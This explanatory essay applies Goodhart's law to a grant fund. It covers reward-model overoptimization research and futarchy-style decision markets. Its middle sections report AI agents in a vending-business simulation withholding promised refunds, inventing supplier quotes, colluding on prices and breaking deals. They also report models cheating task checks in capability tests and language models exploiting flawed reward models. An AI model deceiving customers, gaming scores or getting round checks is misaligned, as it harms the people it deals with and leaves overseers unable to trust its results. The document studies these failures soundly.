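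The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent can sacrifice the omitted attribute without hurting the metric. Depositors care about security, so a project that neglects it may lose deposits too. Suppose the metric captures half the value of security, so that M = x + 0.5y. An agent maximising M then chooses x = 8.94 and y = 4.47, for a total of 13.4 out of a possible 14.1. A metric can therefore omit a good deal and still do little damage, if what it omits affects what it measures. This protection is weakest when the harm arrives late, because depositors who can't see a security hole until somebody exploits it won't leave in time to lower the metric.

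Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep gaining if they regularly reset the metric to the attributes that matter most at the time, as long as the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between resets. In the example, this means rewarding deposits up to 7.07 and then stopping.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model. It compares an agent that acts without any information about the world with one that knows the world well and maximises a reward unrelated to what its designers want. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while an extremely capable robot with a random reward rearranges the world to maximise that reward. Under the paper's conditions, a fixed objective based on outcomes is safe only if the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about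 their preferences or limit the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the results are good as well as safe. The agent in the model finds the exact maximum of its reward over everything the world allows, and in the situations the paper considers, nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless. A formula that ranks 22 applicants is far from this case, but a software agent free to invent its own ways of spending the budget is closer to it.

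### Measuring the turning point

Neither model predicts how soon the turning point comes, but researchers have measured it in language model training, where they can precisely control the pressure on the metric. Developers want the language model to give answers that people prefer, but human judgements are expensive, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then optimise the language model for a high predicted score. Here M is the predicted score and G is people's actual preference.

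The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who made G measurable by replacing people with another model:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, plays the part of the human judges. Its score is G.
2. The gold model compares 100,000 pairs of answers and marks the better one in each.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict those choices. Their scores are M.
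4. The researchers optimise a language model against one of the smaller models. They either generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score ("best-of-n"), or retrain the language model by reinforcement learning.
5. They record the gold score as the pressure increases.

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

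The fund's choice of the top project is a best-of-n selection. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.00 when n is about 147. The gain is 0.93 for the best of 22 applicants and 0.91 for the best of 2,200, so the larger pool gives a slightly worse result. In the normal model, the same increase in applicants nearly doubled the winner's expected effect.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the decline. If errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score could only rise with the metric. They suggest that a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and that optimisation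 then produces answers far longer than any it learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model overrated answers containing apologies. The language model apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

The experiment didn't separate the possible causes. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on quality, can also make the goal decline under pure selection. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their error distributions may have violated the assumptions. Their gold model also only stands in for people, so the curves don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

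### How much evidence supports how much pressure

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). They assume that the answers' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M₀ comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain can't exceed σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM₀)}), where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Increasing K therefore raises this limit only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

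More data therefore helps little. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. Making good use of ten times as many candidates takes between ten and a hundred times as many comparisons. This is a range because the best selection method with a proven guarantee needs more data than the ceiling strictly requires. A fund that attracts ten times as many applicants but has the same few rounds of past results should not expect to choose much better.

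The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M₀, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise and about 0.95 to 0.96 when they did. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply. The theory explains why further optimization stops helping, but not why it does harm.

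Several studies from 2026 find that optimizing other kinds of metric also causes harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models against rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The damage was greatest on questions unlike those used in training, as one would expect from an extremal failure.

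The gold score doesn't always rise first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions during training. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Meanwhile its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The KL divergence at that point was below 0.01, whereas merely picking the better of two answers gives 0.19. (Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL across methods, so this is only a rough indication of how little pressure was needed.)

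Pushing an imperfect metric further doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which the metric overstates every option by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly and selection does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found four possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the metric's error grows among the options that optimisation favours.

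Progress toward the overall goal can continue while a particular harm gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose task success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. A fund that checked only whether lasting deposits had grown could likewise miss a rise in the share of users who lost money to theft.

Replacing the metric partway through helps, but less each time. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh judgements k times, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a benefit proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curve when developers trained language models directly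 on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The best-of-n formula is a partial counterexample, since it correctly extended a curve to 60 times as many candidates. But Gao and colleagues could fit that curve only because they had gold scores for the first 1,000 candidates. A grant fund has no comparable data, because it can measure lasting deposits for just five projects at a time, a year or two after each round, and by then the applicants and the market have changed.

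### Agents that run a business for a score

The closest experiments to a software agent with a grant budget put an AI model in charge of a small business and score it on the money it makes. In the best-known of these, *Epoch AI's Vending-Bench 2*, a test created by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries fail and some customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

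The metric measures profit precisely, so there is hardly any noise to select on. It leaves out how the agent made the money, except where that affects profit. The agent's instructions are to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance", according to Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model Anthropic released in February 2026, finished the year with $8,017. *TechRadar's Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". It also told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices, but Inc. reports that no such quotes existed. In a version of the test with several competing agents, it agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water, and when another rival ran out of a popular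 chocolate bar, it raised its price for that bar by 75%.

Later models didn't follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May, joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the conduct seen before Opus 4.8. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record average of $11,182 in the competitive version. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same contest, proposed a minimum price and soon sold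 below it.

The misconduct may have earned the money, but these results don't prove it. A withheld refund fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell almost exactly, because the agent gives up something the metric omits and gains the same amount in something the metric counts. Opus 4.8 also behaved better and ended with a lower balance. However, it did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate Andon Labs test, so it may have been less capable at this kind of work. The $8,017 and the $11,182 come from different versions of the test, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of harsher tactics.

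The simulation shows which tactics an agent will find and use when its instructions mention only the balance. This is useful to a fund because nobody suggested inventing quotes to the agents. It is harder to say how often a real agent would do the same. The phrase "whatever it takes" invites ruthless conduct, and Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the customers as fictional. The payoff from cheating them also depends on how the simulated customers respond. In a real shop, unpaid refunds would lose the shop some future sales, so the balance would reflect part of the damage.

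Andon Labs has also run real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Total sales were more than $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. Most customers worked in or near the AI industry, and people were available to help with the physical work. These machines can test whether an agent copes with real suppliers and customers, but they are a poor guide to how an agent would behave with millions of dollars to allocate, because the same tactics would earn much more and the people affected would have more reason to respond.

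### When the result depends on what counts as cheating

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating on a task counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

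One could call this extremal Goodhart. When models were too weak to find shortcuts, passing a task's automatic check was good evidence that a model had done the task. With more capable models, a pass can also mean that the model found a way around the check. The check stayed the same, just as the fund's straight line did when a project grew to $400 million.

It also looks adversarial, because the model acts on the scoring procedure. Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes cases where a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise the metric, and the agent finds a factor that affects the metric but had been constant until then. This fits fairly well with a model that has learned to seek passes and discovers that it can influence the checker. Gao and colleagues called a case adversarial only if the model actively manipulates its metric, and they thought the models of 2022 were too weak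 to do so.

Designers can distinguish an extremal failure from an adversarial one by asking whether the model's behaviour depends on information about how it is scored. The language model that kept apologising did not need such information, because training reinforced whatever scored well. If a model examines the checker and changes its approach in response, the designers should treat it as an opponent, whether or not it has goals in any deeper sense. Adding longer tasks to the test would help with an extremal failure, because it extends the range in which the score has been checked, but it would do little against a model that can also get round the checks on the longer tasks.

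The grant fund could face the same decision. Suppose its software agent reports $400 million of deposits, $380 million of which arrived because the agent paid large depositors to stay for the week of measurement. With an automated rule, no one is there to decide whether those deposits count when the figure comes in, so the designers have to settle this in the metric's definition before they know what the agent will try.

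## Correlation, causation and conditional prices

A software agent that pays large depositors to stay for the week of measurement raises deposits without making any application more useful. Its designers had noticed that useful applications attract deposits and hoped that raising deposits would also raise usefulness. Causal Goodhart is the gap between the value of the goal G that people observe where the metric M happens to be high and the value of G that results when somebody makes M high.

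### Observing a number and setting it

A small causal diagram shows where the gap comes from. One arrow runs from "quality" to "deposits" and another from "quality" to "use a year later", because people put money into services that suit them and keep using them. No arrow connects deposits and later use, so in this diagram they rise and fall together only because quality affects both.

Suppose that among past projects, each extra $10 million in deposits was associated with 1,000 more people still using the project a year later. If one grant applicant holds $10 million more than another, the fund should expect it to have 1,000 more lasting users. If the fund pays a bonus that brings in $10 million, it should expect no extra lasting users, because the bonus now determines the level of deposits instead of the project's quality. Statisticians write the average value of the goal G as E[G | M =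 m] when the metric M is observed to equal m, and as E[G | do(M = m)] when somebody sets M to m.

Real diagrams usually have more arrows. A larger pool of deposits lets a lending service make more loans, so perhaps 200 of the 1,000 extra users really do come because of the deposits. The fund's records would show 1,000 in either case, and a longer set of records would only estimate the same 1,000 more precisely. To find the 200, the fund could pay bonuses to projects that it picks at random and compare them with the rest. (Analysts of Optimism's grants used regression instead, which belongs with the discussion of value locked.)

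### When the condition is a choice

The same question arises in a decision market, but there the variable is the choice of an option. The main dispute over futarchy is whether a price conditional on a choice measures the effect of making that choice.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes several ways conditional prices can differ without the condition causing the difference. For example, if a climate treaty does nothing, but voters demand it only after emissions have risen enough to frighten them, emissions will be higher in the cases where the treaty becomes law, and an accurate conditional market will price them higher. In a market open at the time, the chance of a nuclear launch was priced at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, against an implied 5.4% if it did not. The no-fly zone might cause the extra risk,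 or declaring it might reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and likely to do other dangerous things.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A contract on an option pays according to the metric if the option goes ahead. Otherwise the trader gets a refund.
2. Traders therefore care only about the cases in which the option goes ahead, and will pay up to E[M | option chosen].
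3. The decision maker needs E[M | do(choose the option)].
4. The two can differ if the prospects for M influence the choice, or if something else influences both.
5. Letting the market make the choice does not remove those influences, because its prices respond to what traders learn about M.

Hanson and his critics disagree mostly about the fifth step. Dynomight illustrates this step with a proposal to let a market forecast whether a blogger will reinstate a banned commenter after reading the commenter's plea. The blogger reads only pleas priced above 25%. Suppose the price is 30% and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25% and the bet will be cancelled, but if the trader is wrong, the bet stands and the trader loses money. Traders who think the price is too high therefore don't bet, and the price drifts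 up.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) makes an earlier version of this argument. Its example is an election between two candidates, neither of whom affects the risk of a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states of the world, two of which include an attack. Candidate A wins in three states and candidate B in four, with one attack in each group. The conditional probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 among the states where A wins and 1/4 among those where B wins, so a market would wrongly favour B. The election result and the attack are correlated because a foreign dictator's survival affects both.

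Abram Demski and Caspar Oesterheld raised versions of the problem in 2017. Oesterheld argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, rather than causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. Anders_H thought an absolute commitment to let the market alone choose the president would solve the problem, but Dynomight denies that this is enough.

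Dynomight later showed that no payment formula can ensure that traders' bids reflect their views of an option's effect if the exchange refunds everyone when the option fails to reach its threshold. The formula can depend on the trader's purchase price, the closing price and the outcome. Two traders might agree on everything that could happen if the option goes ahead but disagree about what it would have done in the cases where it does not. They expect the same payments, so they will bid the same amount even though they hold different views of the option's effect.

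The proof shows that no price can equal the causal estimate for every possible belief. But futarchy only requires the better option to have the higher price when the choice is made, and whether it does depends on when information arrives.

### Two coins

Dynomight's best-known example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. For each coin, traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which way coin B always lands. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

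Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads and has to choose now. Yet before the announcement, a contract on coin B is worth far more than 59 cents. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price will jump, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. A trader who pays 80 cents therefore gains 20 cents if B is the heads coin and loses nothing if it is the tails coin.

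The bias shrinks if the market sometimes makes mistakes. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson allows for a chance α that the market picks the wrong coin after the announcement, whichever kind of coin B is. The break-even price is then 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

| Chance that the market picks the wrong coin | Price of coin B before the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 |
| 5% | $0.96 |
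| 14% | $0.90 |
| 25% | $0.81 |
| 50% | $0.59 |

In the last row the choice is as good as random, and the price is unbiased.

Bolton Bailey ran the experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Coin B rose to about 90%, and that the gap remained when another user added derivative markets meant to close it. The article also criticizes the test as artificial because traders knew the exact odds, an announcement was scheduled, and the market itself determined whether its condition was met. The exact odds matter least of these. They made the bias easy to see, but traders with only a rough idea of the odds would have the same reason to overbid if they expected news before the decision.

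A more serious limit of the experiment is that the bias did no harm. The organiser used only the closing prices, which came after the announcement and were correct. Flipping B if it is the heads coin and A otherwise gives an 83.6% chance of heads, compared with 60% for choosing A at the start. The experiment shows that people bid on conditional value, the second step of the argument, but not whether a sensible rule would act on the resulting prices.

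A rule that averages prices over two weeks, as in Buterin's bailout example, would be more exposed to early bias. If B traded at 90 cents for 13 days and at zero on the last day, its average would be about 84 cents, and the organiser would flip a coin that everyone knew would land tails. Traders who foresaw this would bid less in the early days, so the price would not stay at 90 cents, but part of the early bias would still count towards the decision.

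Dynomight then changed the example so that the bias lasts until the markets close. Every day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once; if it is 2, everyone learns what coin B is; otherwise, nothing happens. The markets are therefore as likely to close before everyone learns what coin B is as after.

Suppose traders expect the organiser to flip B if the close comes first. The organiser then flips B in 79.5% of all cases (the 50% in which the close comes first, and 59% of the other 50%), and B lands heads in 59% of all cases. The contract is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, which is more than the 60 cents for coin A. So when the close comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

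With these odds, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point. But coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were only 45%, and then the mistake would lower the chance by 15 points whenever the close came first.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that both examples produce badly biased prices. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says it arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody makes a decision that depends on that information. His remedy is to avoid this order of events. He says that he discussed the problem in a 1999 talk, and the slides for his *Conditional Markets* list it among potential problems.

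One way is to set the timing of the decision in advance. If traders know that the decision will immediately follow the prices, they needn't worry that it will depend on information they don't yet have. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends measuring prices over a short period announced in advance, and paying more for information just before that period so that it comes out in time.

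Another approach is to let people with inside knowledge trade. Suppose the grant fund's staff make the final choice and have seen a security report that the traders have not. If the staff can trade, their bids will move the price to reflect the report. But this also gives the people who choose the winners a financial stake in the result, which creates a risk of gaming.

For decisions with no fixed date, Hanson suggests adding an option to wait. In the second coin example, the organiser would hold a market just before each possible closing time, with the options "flip A now", "flip B now" and "decide later". No news can arrive between these prices and the choice, so "flip B now" trades at 59 cents and "flip A now" at 60. Waiting is worth more than either because there is an even chance that the announcement comes before the close, which would raise the chance of heads to 83.6%, and otherwise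 the organiser can still flip A. The average chance of heads is then about 72%. The organiser can choose correctly from the three prices, but has to run a new set of markets every day.

It is harder to tell how often the bias matters in practice. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, where the traders' information favours dismissal but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive. For a simple numerical example of the same reversal, suppose that the shares will be worth $100 if the executive is dismissed, and either $60 or $130, with equal chances, if the executive stays. Dismissal gives the higher average value, $100 against $95. But if the board will learn which case it is in before it decides, it will keep the executive only in the $130 case, so the "keep" contract trades at $130.

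Hanson designed his example as a worst case, and says that most other patterns he tried produced no reversal. But in the share example and both coin examples, the bias favours the option with the most left to learn about it. A fund that compares established lending services with untested projects would regularly face this pattern, and proposers can also create it deliberately. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to exploit conditional prices that belong in the discussion of token price.

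Timing is also a problem. In the original coin example, only the last day's prices were useful. If the fund runs markets for a month but acts on the last hour's prices, it needs enough informed traders in that hour to correct earlier errors. Dynomight raises the same concern about last-minute bidding. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Both hold that early prices are biased and that a trader who is sure of making the last trade has reason to bid honestly. They differ over how closely a real market can approach that condition.

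### The Bronze Bull

Some critics think good timing does not help, because a market can produce a misleading signal without any outside news. Their example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity, which would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Traders believe a country approves such a monument only when its economy is strong. A contract on welfare "if approved" then pays out mostly in good times, so it trades at a high price and the statue gets approved.

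Suppose that welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, with equal chances, and that the statue lowers it by 2. Traders think approval has a 60% chance in good times and a 40% chance in bad times. After an approval, the chance of good times is 60%, and expected welfare is 50 + 0.6 × 50 − 2 = 78. After a rejection, the chance of good times is 40%, and expected welfare is 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70. A rule that picks the option with higher expected welfare would approve the statue by a margin of 8 points, even though the statue lowers welfare.

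The same reasoning can lead the market to reject a good policy. Suppose a bailout raises welfare by 5, but traders see a bailout as a sign of trouble, with a 40% chance of approval in good times and 60% in bad. Expected welfare is then 75 with the bailout and 80 without it, so the market rejects the bailout. The critics add that the effect is strongest when traders know least about the economy, which is when a market that pools their knowledge should be most useful.

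These calculations assume that approval is more likely in good times. Under futarchy, however, the prices determine approval. If "approve" trades at 78 and "reject" at 70, the rule approves the statue whatever the state of the economy. Approval then reveals nothing about the economy, so the "approve" contract is worth 75 − 2 = 73. A rejection that revealed nothing would leave expected welfare at 75. The statue can therefore go ahead only if the "reject" price is below 73, and only a shared belief that a rejection would be bad news could keep it there. That belief is never tested, because no rejection happens.

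Such a belief can persist among small traders. A sceptic who buys a few "reject" contracts at 70 gets a refund when the statue is approved, and so earns nothing for being right. A sceptic with more money can expect to profit by buying until the price of "reject" passes 73. The rule then rejects the statue, and the contracts bought at prices between 70 and 73 have an expected payment of 75. The profit is uncertain because each contract will pay either 100 or 50, but the trader could offset most of that risk by selling welfare contracts that do not depend on the decision.

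A related reply is that traders can treat a high price as evidence that others know something only if their own trades did not produce that price. A trader whose purchase would turn a rejection into an approval learns nothing from the approval, and so should buy the policy only if its effects seem to make it worthwhile.

The critics expect the belief to arise anyway because it saves informed traders money. A trader with bad news about the economy would normally have to sell both contracts, and the exchange will cancel one of the two trades. If everyone believes that bad times lead to rejection, the trader can put all the money into the "reject" market. Traders therefore have a reason to welcome the belief once it exists, but this does not make it true, because the rule still responds only to prices. If both prices fully reflect the news, they are 98 and 100 in good times and 48 and 50 in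 bad times, and the rule rejects the statue in both.

The remaining danger is that prices only partly reflect the news, or that traders must commit before they can see the closing prices. This repeats Hanson's sequence of price, information and decision, with the other traders supplying the information. Self-fulfilling beliefs are therefore possible but not inevitable, and they are easier to sustain where few traders have enough money to reverse a decision. The grant fund is less exposed to this form of the problem than a government voting on statues, because it will fund five projects regardless and its choice of one lending service over another gives little information about the economy.

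### Making some choices at random

If the fund picks an option at random, the choice carries no information about the economy, the quality of a project or anything else that affects the outcome, so the metric's average given the choice is the same as the average that the choice would cause. Randomisation therefore removes the bias. Theorists of decision markets have found that it also solves the problem that experts may lie to influence the choice.

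Suppose an expert forecasts the chance that each of two projects will keep its users. The fund supports the project with the higher forecast and pays the expert 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a single project, an honest forecast maximises the expected payment. With two, suppose the expert believes project A has a 60% chance and project B a 10% chance. Honest forecasts lead the fund to choose A, with an expected payment of 0.76. If the expert claims that A has only a 5% chance, the fund chooses B, and the expected payment rises to 0.91. The expert gains because B's failure is easy to predict and nobody checks the forecast for A.

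*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the fix, a decision scoring rule that divides the payment for the chosen option by the probability that the fund would choose it. If the fund chooses the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time, an honest expert expects to earn 0.95 × (0.76/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.91/0.05) = 1.67. The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects to earn as much as in two separate markets and gains nothing by steering the choice. Lying about A would reduce the expected total to about 1.37.

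Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder proved the general result that every option must have some chance of being chosen if each trader is to do best by reporting honestly, whatever the trader believes. The guarantee covers traders who consider one trade at a time, and does not rule out schemes in which someone misleads the market now to profit later. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown that when the option with the highest forecast is always chosen, a trader can gain by exaggerating the prospects of an inferior option.

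Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more modest arrangement, in which a single expert recommends one option and forecasts its result. Paying the expert a share of the result gives them a reason to recommend honestly, without any randomness in the decision. But the decision maker learns only the recommended option's expected result and gets no reliable forecasts for the others.

Random choices are expensive because some of them are bad. In the running example, the five projects with the best forecasts have true effects of about $9 million each above the average applicant, or $45 million in total. If the fund draws its winners by lot in 5% of rounds, it gives up 5% of that, or $2.25 million a round on average. The payments also become erratic. If the fund awards a single grant and spreads the random 5% evenly over 22 applicants, an outsider has about a 1 in 440 chance through the lottery,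 so the rule must multiply payments on outsiders by about 440, and someone has to hold enough money to cover them.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid this problem. Traders forecast a substitute quantity that the fund can observe for every option, such as an expert panel's later rating of all 22 projects. The fund can then score every forecast even if it always chooses the option with the best forecast. However, the substitute is a second metric standing in for the fund's first, which adds another discrepancy.

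In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market accepts, since dropping a planned change is easier than making a rejected one. He hopes this will give a good estimate of what happens without a proposal, but grants that the estimate for adopted proposals could still be biased. A reader's comment under the post asks whether the bets would have to settle only on the random rejections, and the arithmetic suggests they would. If the market accepts half of all proposals, random rejections make up 2.5% of all proposals and ordinary rejections 50%. Fewer than one rejection in twenty is random, so a price conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

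A small amount of randomness also does little to correct for a belief like the one about the bull. In that example, the belief adds 10 points to the case for the statue, whose true effect is −2. If a coin toss replaces the market's choice in a fraction ε of cases and all bets settle as usual, the belief adds 10 × (1 − ε) points, or 9.5 when ε is 5%. The decision would reverse only if more than 80% of choices were random.

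### Settling only the random cases

Dynomight prefers a scheme in which traders can win or lose money only when the decision is random. The decision maker announces in advance that they will roll a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker does whatever seems best, using the prices as a guide. If it shows 20, the bets stand and a coin toss makes the decision. Traders should therefore bid based on the decision's causal effects. Dynomight also describes making bets larger as they become less likely to count, which is the same correction that a decision scoring rule makes.

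Conditional markets are a natural way to choose which randomised trials to fund. Dynomight imagines markets on the results of a hundred expensive trials. The organisers would run 5% of them, picked at random, refund the bets on the rest, and use the forecasts to choose more trials worth funding. There is only slight evidence that traders can forecast trial results. In *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, niplav and Claude+ (2024) scored Manifold markets on two self-experiments, one on a time-management method and one on vitamin D. Both did better than an uninformed forecast, with logarithmic scores of about −0.33 against −0.69. niplav and Claude+ describe their own statistical assumptions as cherry-picked.

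Even with honest traders, the scheme works only for decision makers who agree to take part, as comments on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* point out. A company that fears a lawsuit from Apple cannot commit Apple to tossing a coin over whether to sue. The scheme also doesn't directly show the effect of an outcome that depends on luck or skill, such as completing a difficult project, because the decision maker can only toss a coin over whether to attempt it.

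The critics who proposed the Bronze Bull also argue that random settlement makes manipulation very cheap. In their example, two firms compete for a public contract. In 1% of cases, officials pick the winner by coin toss and settle the bets. In the other 99%, they refund all bets and give the contract to the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. The worse firm, Pork, Inc., can raise its market price by betting on itself. If B is the value of the public contract and L is the amount Pork bets, its expected gain is 0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.01 × L/2. Pork therefore expects to profit as long as L is below 158.4 × B, which the critics round to 160 × B.

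The arithmetic is right, but some of the assumptions are generous to Pork. The formula treats the full value of the contract as profit and ignores the interest that Pork could earn elsewhere. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* uses 4% a year as the return on a savings account. For markets that stay open for a month, the sums are:

| Assumptions | Most that Pork could commit |
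|---|---|
| As the critics have them | 158 times the contract's value |
| Pork also loses a month's interest at 4% a year | 95 times |
| Pork also makes a profit of only 10% on the contract | 9.5 times |
| The same, with 10% of cases settled at random | 1.4 times |

One assumption works in the other direction, which is that Pork loses its whole stake whenever the bets on it stand. A buyer who overpays by 30% loses much less than that on average. The exact multiple therefore means little, but at 1% random settlement it is still far above one on any reasonable assumptions, which supports the critics' worry.

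In an ordinary market, other traders would bet against Pork and take its money, but here they have little reason to. The bets on Pork stand in only one of 200 cases. When they do, a trader who puts up $1 million against a price that is wrong by 30% gains $300,000 on average. The expected gain is therefore $1,500, while a month's interest on $1 million is about $3,300. The price would have to be wrong by about 67% for the trade to match that interest.

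Readers of the scheme have suggested two ways to reduce the money that honest traders must lock up. An organiser could run 100 markets together and announce that all but one, picked at random, will refund their bets. Traders could then use the same dollar in all 100, and the interest in the example would fall to about $33 per market. Or traders could post lottery tickets that pay out only if the bet stands. If the chance of that is 1 in 200, tickets worth $1 million should cost about $5,000. Pork could use the same facilities, so its costs would fall too. But other traders would expect to win whatever Pork expected to lose. This is the usual defence against manipulation, and it would work again if enough informed traders took part.

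Where nobody will accept a lottery, a chance event can sometimes replace it. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of markets that settle only if an election is extremely close, when the winner is almost random. But a narrow result can cause trouble, such as riots if one candidate disputes it, so the estimate might apply only to close elections.

Another substitute is statistical control, which uses a separate market for each combination of decision and circumstances, such as "executive dismissed, recession". Dynomight dislikes this because the designers must identify every common cause in advance. Anders_H noted that it also multiplies the number of markets. Ten yes-or-no circumstances and 22 projects would require more than 22,000 markets.

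### Conditional markets in practice

Manifold users let a decision market play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before the betting began. In each round, traders priced the market's chance of winning the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and the market played the move with the highest price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the market won 4–3, but expresses doubt about whether the result means anything. Random moves would win such a match about half the time.

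In the mid-2000s, the car maker Ford ran a prediction market that was closer to a real case. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz analysed it in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, along with markets at Google and a third company. Ford employees bet on whether proposed car features would attract enough customer interest if Ford tested them in conventional market research. Such research is expensive, and Ford hoped the prices would show which features were worth testing.

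Features with high prices performed about as well as the prices implied. Those with low and middling prices did far worse than implied, and features whose prices fell below the starting price never reached the required level of interest. Cowgill and Zitzewitz call this a very large optimism bias. Ford also told them that it had not shown some of the features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on those features instead of settling them at zero.

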